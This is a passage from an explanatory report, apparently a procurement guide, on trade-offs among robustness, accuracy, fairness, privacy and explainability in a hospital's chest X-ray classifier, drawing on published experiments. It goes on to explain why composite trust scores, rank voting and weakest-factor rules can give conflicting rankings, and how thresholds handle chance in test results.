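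Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between images from different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in L∞ distance, while a typical attack can change a pixel by only 0.031. Classes in the other three datasets were also separated by more than a typical attack can change an image, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. By contrast, the classes overlap in the data that Tsipras and colleagues described.

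However, two patients' X-rays will nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, which makes the L∞ distance between them large even if one shows a collapsed lung that is almost too faint to see. A finite dataset can therefore look well separated even though an attacker could turn some urgent images into plausible routine ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible images, though they expect close pairs to be rare.

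*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of overlap. The researchers examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Assuming that people would classify every other image correctly, the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90 per cent. The study is small, but it suggests that 100 per cent robust accuracy is not a realistic expectation at this attack limit.

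A developer may not be able to find a good classifier even if one exists. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8 per cent of ordinary training images and about 93 per cent of attacked ones. On new images, the figures were 83.5 and 43.5 per cent. The network could therefore fit both goals at once on the training data, but it generalised less well, especially under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also presents generalisation as the main difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

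### What more data and larger models have done

Training at larger scale has improved both accuracy and robustness. A CIFAR-10 model trained by Mądry and colleagues' method classifies about 87 per cent of ordinary images correctly and 47 per cent under the PGD attack. Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger network and 500 million images, most of them synthetic, to train the model that leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10. It classifies about 94 per cent of ordinary images correctly and 74 per cent under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, about the human level, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. Better algorithms could reduce that time.

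Papers on robust models rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel calculated the difference in ordinary accuracy between the two for the 186 models in his survey, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack limit | All robust models against ordinary ones of similar design | All robust models against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust models against the best ordinary model |
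|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | −3.5 | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | −7.6 | −12.0 | −5.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | −8.5 | −17.9 | −13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | −17.5 | −29.5 | −21.2 |

The first column of figures is the fairest measure of how much robust training lowers performance, although about half the comparisons use a related design because no figure for the exact one was available. Two robust models each scored about 0.4 points higher than their ordinary counterparts.

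The choice of baseline can change a buyer's decision. On unaltered images, Bartoldson and colleagues' model is 1.1 points less accurate than RobustBench's ordinary classifier, which gets nothing right under attack. The robust model therefore makes fewer errors overall if attackers alter more than about 1.5 per cent of images. Against the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5 per cent, that threshold rises to about 7 per cent, assuming that model also fails completely under attack. Few hospitals would expect attackers to alter that many images, but an attacker who targeted only images of collapsed lungs could do serious harm by altering far fewer.

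Training against a stronger attack can lower ordinary accuracy much more than it raises robust accuracy. In one test in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), it raised robust accuracy from 50.72 to 50.91 per cent but cut ordinary accuracy from 82.09 to 77.57. The paper's own method slightly improved both over the starting figures, to 51.00 and 82.63. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

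The effect of model size has also changed since the early studies. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites later work in which larger ImageNet models generally withstood AutoAttack better. For language models, it reports that size alone doesn't consistently help, but that larger models gain more from defensive training. A maker who switched to a larger model for reading referral letters therefore couldn't assume it would resist prompt injection better.

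### Robustness and fairness

A drop of a few points in average accuracy can fall mostly on one kind of image. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Every class had the same number of images.

| Class | Error on ordinary images, ordinary training | Error on ordinary images, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
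|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |

The cat class, which was already the hardest of these, had the largest drop in ordinary accuracy and the smallest gain in robustness. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with another network, another dataset, L2 attacks and randomized smoothing.

They also proved that this must happen in a simple case where one of two classes is more spread out than the other and the classifier draws a straight boundary between them. Suppose each X-ray has a single score. Routine images average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and urgent images average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If the two classes are equally common, the cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34. It misses 12 per cent of urgent images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of routine ones.

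If an attacker can move any score by 1, the worst attack brings the two averages to −1 and 1, and the best cut-off against it is 0.24. On ordinary images, this cut-off misses 19 per cent of urgent cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of routine ones. The average error rises only from 8.5 to 10 per cent, but the number of urgent patients sent to the wrong queue rises by more than half.

Xu and colleagues proposed a training method that limits how far any class's error may exceed the average. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a significant improvement from another method, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still found the results of such fixes unsatisfactory. These experiments compare classes of object, so the hospital can't use them to determine whether adversarial training would widen the gap between men and women.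 It might if one sex's X-rays were harder to classify.

### Privacy and fairness

Differentially private training often reduces accuracy. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested which groups lose the most accuracy. They cut the number of eights in a dataset of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, the model still classified 97 per cent of eights and 99 per cent of twos correctly. With private training at ε = 6.23, those figures fell to 77 and 98 per cent.

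The cap on each record's influence and the added noise both contribute to the lower accuracy on eights. An unfamiliar digit needs a larger correction to the model. Early in training, the average correction for eights had a size of about 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. A cap of 1 reduces a correction of 3 to a third of its size and a correction of 12 to a twelfth. Each batch of 256 images also contained only two or three eights, so the noise could easily obscure what they had in common. With the cap but no noise, accuracy on eights was 93 per cent.

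Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects on tweets in African-American English and on photographs of faces, where accuracy fell more for the 500 darker-skinned faces than for the 29,500 lighter-skinned ones. Group size did not fully explain this, since accuracy was good for reptiles, a fairly small class of animals. They also trained a small language model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private version was worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words but much better for people with extremely small vocabularies, because it tended to predict very common words.

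Part of this conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, adding or removing five patients changes the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. If a classifier had a 1 per cent chance of learning to recognise a rare condition without those five patients' X-rays, it would have at most a 1.65 per cent chance with them. But for 500 eights at ε = 6.23, the same calculation gives a factor too large to rule anything out. The definition therefore doesn't explain the loss of 20 points, much of which is probably due to the training method.

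Simple remedies are hard to use here. A developer would normally show the model the rare group's images more often or give them more weight, but the usual privacy calculation is then no longer valid. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) changes the private training itself to try to prevent unequal losses. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure that would help a buyer:

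cost of privacy to a group = accuracy without privacy − average accuracy with privacy

For the digits, the loss is 20 points for eights and 1 point for twos, a gap of 19 points. The hospital could ask for the same calculation using the share of urgent cases caught in each patient group.

### Robustness and privacy

Adversarial training trains a model to give the same answer when a training image is changed slightly. If the model does this much better for training images than for new ones, an attacker can use the difference to work out which images it was trained on, which is called membership inference. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six defences against adversarial examples in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, and all six made membership inference easier.

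On CIFAR-10, the attacker's advantage rose from 0.15 for an ordinary model to 0.51 for one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained model classified 96 per cent of attacked training images correctly, but only 47 per cent of attacked test images. The advantage also grew with the size of the changes the model was trained to withstand, from 0.33 at 2/255 to 0.45 at 4/255. On a set of face photographs, the largest increase was 4.5 times.

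However, similarly robust models can leak different amounts. Another of the six defences had almost the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 46.5 per cent, but an advantage of only 0.34. On the face photographs, the same defence was more robust than standard adversarial training and leaked less. So the hospital may be able to reduce leakage without losing robustness, if the maker is willing to try more than one method.

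Adding differential privacy would limit the leak, but it could bring back the losses for small groups. Training on hundreds of millions of synthetic images might also reduce it, since each real image would matter less. But the image generator also learned from real images, so the tester would have to run the membership attack on the original patients' X-rays to check whether it does.

### Explanation and privacy

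Explanations give outsiders more information about a model. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) examines explanations that give each input feature a number for its influence on the result. A model is often more certain about its training records, so small changes to those records affect the result less and the numbers vary less. An attacker can therefore guess that a record was in the training set if the variation is below a threshold.

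The attack worked on shopping records and on records of Texas hospital stays, which had 6,170 features each. The Texas model had badly overfitted, with 98 per cent accuracy on its training records and 52 per cent on new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on records of diabetic patients, where the model's accuracy was 64 per cent on training records and 61 per cent on new ones. It also failed on photographs, because the variation differed too much between images. That is mildly reassuring for a hospital that wants heat maps, though a better attack could still succeed.

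Explanations gave no extra information to an attacker who could already calculate the model's loss on each record. They are more useful to an attacker when the system otherwise gives only a label, as the X-ray classifier does.

Some types of explanation are safer than others. SmoothGrad, which averages the influence numbers over many noisy copies of the input, gave the attacker no advantage. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because the noisy copies are unlike real data, which may also make the explanation less faithful to the model. Explanations that show the training examples with the most influence on a result are much riskier. With enough queries, the researchers could recover almost an entire training set in some cases. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk. Hospitals therefore have reason to be cautious about showing outside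 clinics "similar past cases" drawn from real patients.

Later work has mostly found more privacy risks in explanations. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that more refined methods such as integrated gradients also leak membership in the training data, though generally less than raw gradients. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which simple models built to imitate a black box were easier to attack than the black box. A maker who published a short set of rules to explain the classifier might therefore expose more patients than the classifier does. *DeepLeak* (2026) covers attacks that use explanations to infer a person's race or gender or to reconstruct a face, but also methods that compute explanations with differential privacy.

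### Factors that improve together

Several factors get worse when a model fits its training data much better than new data, so reducing that gap can improve more than one of them. Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on photographs of house numbers and added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.7 to 93.1 per cent and robust accuracy from 54.2 to 57.9 per cent. The difference in robust accuracy between training and test images fell from 26 points to 6. The smaller gap should also make membership inference harder, although Yang and colleagues didn't test that. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

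Adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly with handwritten digits, and the benefit disappeared as they added training images. A developer with only a few hundred X-rays of a rare condition might improve both accuracy and robustness.

Robustness can also help with explanation. Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each model's loss, and the maps from robust models matched what people see in the images much better than those from standard models. A radiologist might find such a map easier to use, but it would still need the usual tests of fidelity.

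### Which conflicts the hospital could avoid

The evidence for each pair is of a different kind, and none of these experiments used chest X-rays.

| Pair | What is proved | What depends on the method | What the maker would have to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | A limit for data with weak features that an attacker can reverse | The loss on benchmark photographs | Whether faint collapsed lungs survive the permitted changes |
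| Robustness and fairness | Harm to the more varied of two classes, with a straight boundary | The size of the gap between classes | Missed cases by sex, age and hospital |
| Privacy and fairness | A limit on learning from a handful of records at small ε | Losses for groups of several hundred | Accuracy for each group at the promised ε |
| Robustness and privacy | Nothing general | The leak at a given level of robustness | Membership inference on the robust version |
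| Explanation and privacy | Nothing general, but showing training records reveals them directly | The leak from influence numbers | Membership inference with the heat maps included |

The effects of combining three or more factors are even harder to predict. A classifier that is robust, private and explained could have several of these conflicts at once, and results for pairs of factors don't show whether the losses would add up, overlap or partly cancel.

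### What NIST says about trade-offs

NIST acknowledges in its framework that the factors can conflict, for example interpretability with privacy, or accuracy with interpretability. It also warns that when data are sparse, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. This is close to what happened with the eights. According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should choose openly and be able to justify its choice.

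No experiment can determine how many missed collapsed lungs a given amount of privacy is worth to the hospital. But the hospital also needs to know how to measure the trade-off and who should take part in the decision. NIST lists guidance on trade-offs among its top priorities in the roadmap that accompanies the framework, as work it "intends" to do with others, but gives no date for it.

A maker could truthfully report robust accuracy from an adversarially trained version of the classifier, ε from a private version and miss rates from an ordinary version, even though no single version achieves all three. To prevent this, the hospital's contract should require every result to come from the version that the hospital will install. It should also require the same results for an ordinary version, so that the hospital can see what each improvement made worse.

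## Can the factors be combined into a single score?

Even if every result comes from the version the hospital will install, the hospital may have to choose between a more accurate product and a more robust one. Several researchers have proposed formulas that combine results on separate factors into one number. The number is easy to calculate, but equally reasonable formulas can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

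### Published formulas

De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022), in *ComplAI*, present software that scores a model on five factors and adds the results into an "AI Trust Factor":

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a percentage score on one factor, and each w is its weight. Most of the scores come from counterfactuals, which are versions of an input changed just enough to alter the model's answer. For a rejected loan application, a counterfactual might be the same application with a monthly income of $7,000 instead of $5,000. Explainability is high if changing one or two features is usually enough to alter the answer. Robustness depends on the average distance between an input and its counterfactual. The fairness score comes from comparing the model's answers for similar people from different groups and taking the worst result. The drift score is high if the same features matter most on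 new data as on the training data.

Experts in the subject are supposed to set the weights for each use, but De and colleagues weighted all the factors equally in their tests. The table shows their results for four models trained on medical insurance records.

| Model | Explainability | Robustness | Drift | Performance | Fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 93.65 | 89.46 | 98.65 | 95.30 | 63.06 | 88.28 |
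| Boosted decision trees | 98.49 | 58.26 | 87.74 | 93.40 | 90.31 | 85.69 |
| Support-vector machine | 94.72 | 88.42 | 85.23 | 61.94 | 93.37 | 84.68 |
| Logistic regression | 97.67 | 3.20 | 97.90 | 92.48 | 80.77 | 74.45 |

The neural network comes first although it has the lowest fairness score. If fairness had a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.20, the decision trees would come first. Logistic regression gets a respectable total despite having almost no robustness. Its high explainability and low robustness may have the same cause, since a model whose answer flips after a small change to one feature is easy to explain by counterfactuals and easy to fool.

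A more basic problem is that the drift column may be reversed. De and colleagues define the score so that higher is better, but their discussion describes the two models with the highest scores as the most susceptible to drift. If the discussion is right, correcting the column puts the support-vector machine first and the neural network third, and nobody could detect the problem from the totals alone.

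De and colleagues don't rely on the total alone. Their process for releasing a model sets a minimum for each score, and in a worked example they reject a loan model because it treats unmarried women badly, without reporting a total. (The software can't score the X-ray classifier, because it doesn't support images.)

Cirne and Calambur (2024), in *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML*, build a score from NIST's seven factors. They put all the measurements in one list, M, and the weights in another, S, then multiply each measurement by its weight and add the results:

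W = M · Sᵀ

Some weights are negative, so crashes and wrong answers lower the score. Yes-or-no items, such as whether customers can get a report on the training data, count as 1 or 0. The formula replaces any total below −1 with −1 and any total above 1 with 1. The example in the paper scores 0.635557.

Reporting the score to six decimal places suggests far more precision than its inputs allow. The score measures bias by the number of reported and confirmed cases, which new versions of the model can offset. A patient whose X-ray waits in the wrong queue will seldom know that the classifier put it there, so a biased classifier could have no reported cases. A maker could also raise its score by publishing a report on its training data, even if the report showed that the data were poor.

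Language models have been given similar scores. *DecodingTrust* (2023), by Boxin Wang and colleagues, tests them from eight perspectives, and a public leaderboard based on it reports the average. Three of the eight are kinds of robustness, so an average that looks equally weighted gives robustness three-eighths of the weight.

A "trustworthiness score" can also rate a single prediction, as in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues, 2023). If a program reports a person in an image, the paper's method checks whether a face, a palm or legs appear in the same place. This could help someone decide whether to believe that result, but it doesn't combine factors for a whole system.

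### Two classifiers, two winners

Suppose the hospital has narrowed its choice to classifiers A and B, and that every score runs from 0 to 1.

| Factor | How the hospital calculates it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary images classified correctly | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | Share classified correctly under attack | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fairness | 1 minus the difference in miss rates between women and men | 0.90 | 0.75 |
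| Privacy | 1 minus the advantage of a membership inference attack | 0.85 | 0.71 |

A is better on three of the four factors and wins narrowly on the ordinary mean. Small changes to the rule for combining the factors reverse the result.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.74 | A |
| Mean with a weight of 0.27 for robustness and equal weights for the rest | 0.738 | 0.739 | B |
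| Mean after rescaling robustness so that 0.2 counts as 0 and 0.8 as 1 | 0.72 | 0.77 | B |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) | 0.68 | 0.74 | B |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |

These rules are all plausible. A tester might rescale robustness this way if the worst product on the market scored 0.2 and the best 0.8. Few people could explain why robustness should have a weight of exactly 0.25 rather than 0.27.

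### Why the winner changes

Statisticians had already met these problems in indices that rank countries by, say, prosperity or competitiveness. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a technical guide to building such indices. This involves putting the indicators on a common scale, weighting them and choosing a rule for combining them, and each step can change the ranking.

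A common scale is hard to create because scores that all run from 0 to 1 still have no common unit. A leads B by 0.15 on both accuracy and fairness. The accuracy lead means 150 fewer errors per 1,000 ordinary images. The fairness lead means that the average gap in waiting time between women and men with urgent cases is 33 minutes shorter (0.15 × the earlier difference of 220 minutes between the two queues). Taking the mean of the scores counts these two benefits as equal, although nobody has decided that they are.

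Accuracy and robustness can share a unit, since both count errors. If attackers alter a share q of the images, the proportion that each classifier gets right is

A: 0.95 − 0.65q

B: 0.80 − 0.10q

A makes fewer errors unless attackers alter more than 27 per cent of the images. Giving accuracy and robustness equal weight amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of them, which is unrealistic for most hospitals. The right weight here depends mainly on the share of images that attackers alter, which the hospital can try to estimate. It can't estimate in the same way how many minutes of waiting a given loss of privacy is worth, so that weight has to be a value judgement.

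An arithmetic mean also lets strength on one factor make up for any weakness on another. A classifier that scored 0.99 on the other three factors and zero on robustness would have a mean of 0.7425 and rank above B. The geometric mean would give it zero. In 2010, the United Nations replaced the arithmetic mean in its Human Development Index with a geometric one, so that countries could no longer make up so easily for a very low result in health, education or income.

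The geometric mean also has a weakness: its result depends on whether the hospital counts successes or failures. Classifier A falls short of a perfect score by 0.05, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.15, and B by 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.29. The geometric mean of these shortfalls is 0.15 for A and 0.26 for B. Smaller is better, so A now ranks first. With the ordinary mean, counting failures instead of successes would not change the ranking.

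When factors overlap, the mean gives unstated extra weight to what they share. Standards put adversarial robustness under both reliability and security, so the hospital might count the same attack test twice. The mean would then be 0.66 for A and 0.73 for B. The original four scores already count some errors twice. An image that a classifier gets wrong without any attack also counts as wrong under attack, so B's errors on ordinary images lower both its accuracy and its robustness. The hospital could instead define robustness as the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. That share is 0.32 for A and 0.88 for B, and the means become 0.75 and 0.78.

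Two scores can also conflict, with one tending to fall as the other rises. *Position* (2026), a paper on what leaderboards can prove, notes that some benchmarks combine opposing criteria, so a model's low win rate may reflect a conflict between tasks rather than weak performance.

The total also hides uncertainty. Suppose A's fairness score of 0.90 comes from the hospital's earlier comparison of miss rates, where the confidence interval for the gap ran from −0.04 to 0.24. The true fairness score could then be anywhere from 0.76 to 1, which alone puts A's mean between 0.715 and 0.775. A buyer who sees only the totals, 0.75 for A and 0.74 for B, cannot tell that this range is wider than A's lead.

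### Arrow's theorem

A hospital that distrusts the numbers might use only each factor's ranking of the systems. It would no longer need a common unit, but a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 limits how it could combine the rankings. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applies the theorem to scientists choosing between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity, treating the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. The theorem applies in the same way to factors and classifiers.

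Arrow set four conditions for a rule that turns several rankings into one:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
- **Weak Pareto.** If one system is better than another on every factor, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of A and B depends only on how each factor ranks A against B, and not on any other system.
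- **Non-dictatorship.** No factor always decides the result on its own.

With at least three systems, no rule based only on rankings can meet all four conditions.

Counting how many factors favour each system shows what can go wrong. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this example in the results of three older language models on logic questions, where a shorter time and a shorter answer are better:

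| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so the comparisons form a cycle and give no overall ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched in the same benchmark.

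Adding up ranks avoids cycles but lets irrelevant systems affect the outcome. With only A and B, A ranks first on three factors and second on one, for a total of 5, while B has 7. The lower total wins, so the hospital prefers A. If three more makers submit products that are worse than both A and B on accuracy, fairness and privacy, but have robustness scores between 0.30 and 0.70, A drops to fifth on robustness. Its total rises to 8, while B still has 7. The hospital now prefers B, although nothing about A or B has changed. B's maker could cause this reversal by submitting the three weak products itself.

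This happens in practice too. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on a history test, then added a sixteenth that was less accurate than any of them. Claude 3 Opus, which had been third, fell behind two models it had beaten. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. Rankings based on a mean can reverse in the same way if each factor is rescaled by the best and worst products on the market, because a new worst product changes the scale.

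### When the theorem applies

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three systems to compare, so it doesn't explain why A and B change places in the table of rules. It also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, therefore distinguish ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, from cardinal ones, which combine numerical scores.

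Okasha draws on work by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that numbers avoid Arrow's problem only if they are comparable from one voter to another. Suppose the hospital knows that the step from 0.3 to 0.5 in robustness is as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.7, but can't compare steps in robustness with steps in privacy. It could then stretch the robustness scale without losing any information, and a mean would give a different ranking each time. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) makes this point about tests of optimisation software. If the criteria have different scales or the tests differ in difficulty, one can argue that the numbers aren't comparable, and a method that therefore uses only the rankings has Arrow's problem again.

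The factors can be combined into a single score if their scales are comparable. They can also be combined if each has its own scale with a true zero and no negative values, because percentage changes are then comparable. The geometric mean relies on this. With it, multiplying every robustness score by ten doesn't change the order of A and B, but moving the zero or counting failures instead of successes can reverse it.

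Proportions such as accuracy and robust accuracy have fixed scales, so comparing them is meaningful in the technical sense the theorem requires. Okasha warns that being meaningful in this sense doesn't give the comparison a purpose. For example, "A's accuracy is higher than its privacy" may be well defined but useless to the hospital.

The escape also leaves many acceptable rules. Okasha connects this with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists could agree on the criteria for a good theory, weight them differently, and reasonably choose different theories. The hospital is in a similar position. The mean and the geometric mean both rank a system higher if it is better on every factor, and neither depends on one factor alone, but they rank A and B differently. For a choice between two systems with numerical scores, having too many acceptable rules is a more serious problem than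 Arrow's.

The analogy with voting has critics, including Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga, to whom Okasha has replied. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) describes a debate over whether theory choice can be modelled this way at all. One possible objection is that voters can rank candidates however they like, while a classifier's measured accuracy is fixed. A hospital comparing three products could raise this objection, because it only needs a rule that works for those three and can check whether it does. The objection is weaker for a regulator that publishes one rule for all future products, since it can't know what rankings will turn up.

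Gordienko and colleagues studied real rankings of various sets of three to five models. They treated each measure as a vote and counted how often majority voting gave a consistent ranking.

| Three measures used | Share of cases with a consistent ranking |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

Voting worked perfectly when the three measures were nearly the same. It worked almost as well in the middle row, but the two accuracy measures could usually outvote the third, which is double counting again. Trustworthiness factors are supposed to measure different things, so the last row is probably the best guide to how voting would work on them.

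Zhang and Hardt found a similar pattern in benchmarks that combine many tasks. They mixed random labels into some tasks, which reduces a task's influence on the mean without changing the order of the models within it. Across seven cardinal benchmarks, the more the tasks disagreed, the further the overall ranking could shift (correlation 0.96). In the Open LLM Leaderboard, where tasks disagreed a lot, one of 100 models could move about 45 places even when at least half of each task's labels stayed intact. These results are close to worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture that changed the ranking most. But someone who wanted a particular product to win could search for favourable weights in the same way.

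### Is a system only as strong as its weakest factor?

NIST writes in its framework that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this is a formula:

score = the lowest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

It prevents a strength from hiding a fatal weakness and ranks B above A. It also needs no weights, which may make it look more objective than a mean.

But the minimum ignores every score except the lowest. A classifier with 0.70 on robustness and 0.99 on everything else would tie with B, and both would rank below one that scored 0.71 on all four factors. Few hospitals would accept 28 points less accuracy for one point more robustness. Breaking ties by the second-lowest score would separate the first classifier from B, but the one with 0.71 on every factor would still rank first.

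The rule also relies heavily on comparable scales, because someone has to determine which factor is weakest. A's weakest factor might be privacy if the limit on the attacker's changes is small enough, but every classifier on the market would score zero if the limit were large enough. Adding a factor can never raise the minimum, so a maker who tests fewer factors has an advantage.

NIST doesn't present the remark as a formula, and the rest of its text is hard to reconcile with one. In the same paragraph, NIST says that some factors matter more than others in a given situation, and it expects organisations to balance them against one another. If the overall score were simply the lowest factor score, there would be nothing to balance, because only raising that lowest score would improve the result.

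A better version of the weakest-factor rule divides each score by the level the hospital needs and takes the lowest result. Suppose a hospital uses only its own X-ray machines on a closed network, and needs 0.90 for accuracy, 0.25 for robustness, 0.85 for fairness and 0.80 for privacy. A's lowest ratio is 1.06 and B's is 0.88, so only A is adequate on every factor. Another hospital accepts images from outside clinics over the internet, and needs 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70 for the same factors. A's lowest ratio is now 0.50, because of its robustness, and B's is 1.01, so only B is adequate. The rule should give different answers here because the hospitals have different needs.

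In this form the rule is just a set of thresholds, since the lowest ratio is at least 1 exactly when a system meets all of them. NIST's remark then makes sense as a warning that excellence on one factor doesn't make up for failure on another that the hospital needs. The rule doesn't help the hospital choose between two systems that both pass, and it still requires value judgements, which are now made in setting the thresholds instead of the weights.

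### The case for a score

The strongest reason for having a score is that people have to choose anyway. If the hospital buys A, it accepts less robustness in return for more accuracy, fairness and privacy, whether or not anyone wrote down a weight. A purchasing committee that votes on four separate results may weight them inconsistently from one purchase to the next, and the losing maker would have nothing specific to challenge. If the committee publishes a weight of 0.25, someone can point out that it assumes attacks on half of all images, and the committee can correct it.

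A regulator with hundreds of products and a few inspectors also has to decide which products to examine first, and even a crude score may be better than alphabetical order. The regulator only has to find the products near the bottom, so it matters less that the score can't separate 0.75 from 0.74.

A score can also help monitor one system over time, which is one of the uses Cirne and Calambur intend. The weights stay the same, so a sudden drop probably means that something has changed. A steady score is less informative, because a gain from new documentation could offset a fall in robustness.

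Users of country indices accept these limits, and the better indices have procedures for dealing with them. The OECD followed the steps in its handbook when it built an index of fiscal advocacy. It started from an agreed concept, asked an expert group to advise on the variables and weights, and ran statistical checks on the result. The hospital could do something similar with radiologists, security staff and patients, as long as they agreed on the weights before seeing which maker would benefit.

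The hospital should then test how easily the result changes. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the exam questions and recalculated the rankings. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 per cent of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6 per cent. The hospital could resample its X-rays in the same way, and also vary the weights and the rule. If one classifier were better on every factor, any sensible rule would choose it and the weights would hardly matter.

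When no model is clearly best, a shortlist may represent the results more accurately than a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models in which each one beats every model outside the group. Across 80 datasets, their procedure gave a consistent ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21, and a reduced list of candidates for 18 of the remaining 19.

The most useful number for comparing A and B is probably the robustness weight at which their ranking reverses. If the other three factors share the remaining weight equally, A ranks higher until robustness counts for about 26.8 per cent of the total, and B ranks higher above that. The hospital can discuss whether attacks on its X-rays are a serious enough danger to justify that weight, which would be hard to do from the scores of 0.75 and 0.74 alone.

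## How do assessors reach an overall judgement without a single score?

The hospital can decide whether to buy a classifier without combining its results into a single score. It can require the classifier to pass on every factor, set the results side by side, have a reviewer weigh conflicts between the results, or ask for a written argument that the classifier is good enough for this hospital. Assessors often combine these methods.

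### A pass on every factor

With separate thresholds, the hospital rejects any classifier that misses the limit on any factor, however good its other results are.

The hospital still has to allow for chance in the test results. Suppose it requires the classifier to catch at least 80 per cent of urgent cases, and the classifier catches 85 of the 100 in the test. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 77 to 91 per cent, so the true rate could well be below the required minimum. The hospital could require the lower end of the interval to reach 80 per cent, but if the classifier still caught 85 per cent, the test would need about 250 urgent images.

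A good product can also fail by chance. If each of five tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a classifier that deserves to pass, and the errors are independent, the classifier will fail at least one test 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^5). Retests reduce this problem, but a classifier allowed unlimited retests will eventually pass by luck, so the contract should set the number of retests.

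With thresholds, a system also fails whether it misses by a little or a lot, and passing each test separately doesn't show that it can handle combinations of conditions. For example, if the noise test doesn't report results for women and men separately, and the fairness test uses only clear images, neither test shows how well the classifier works on grainy images of women.

### Profiles

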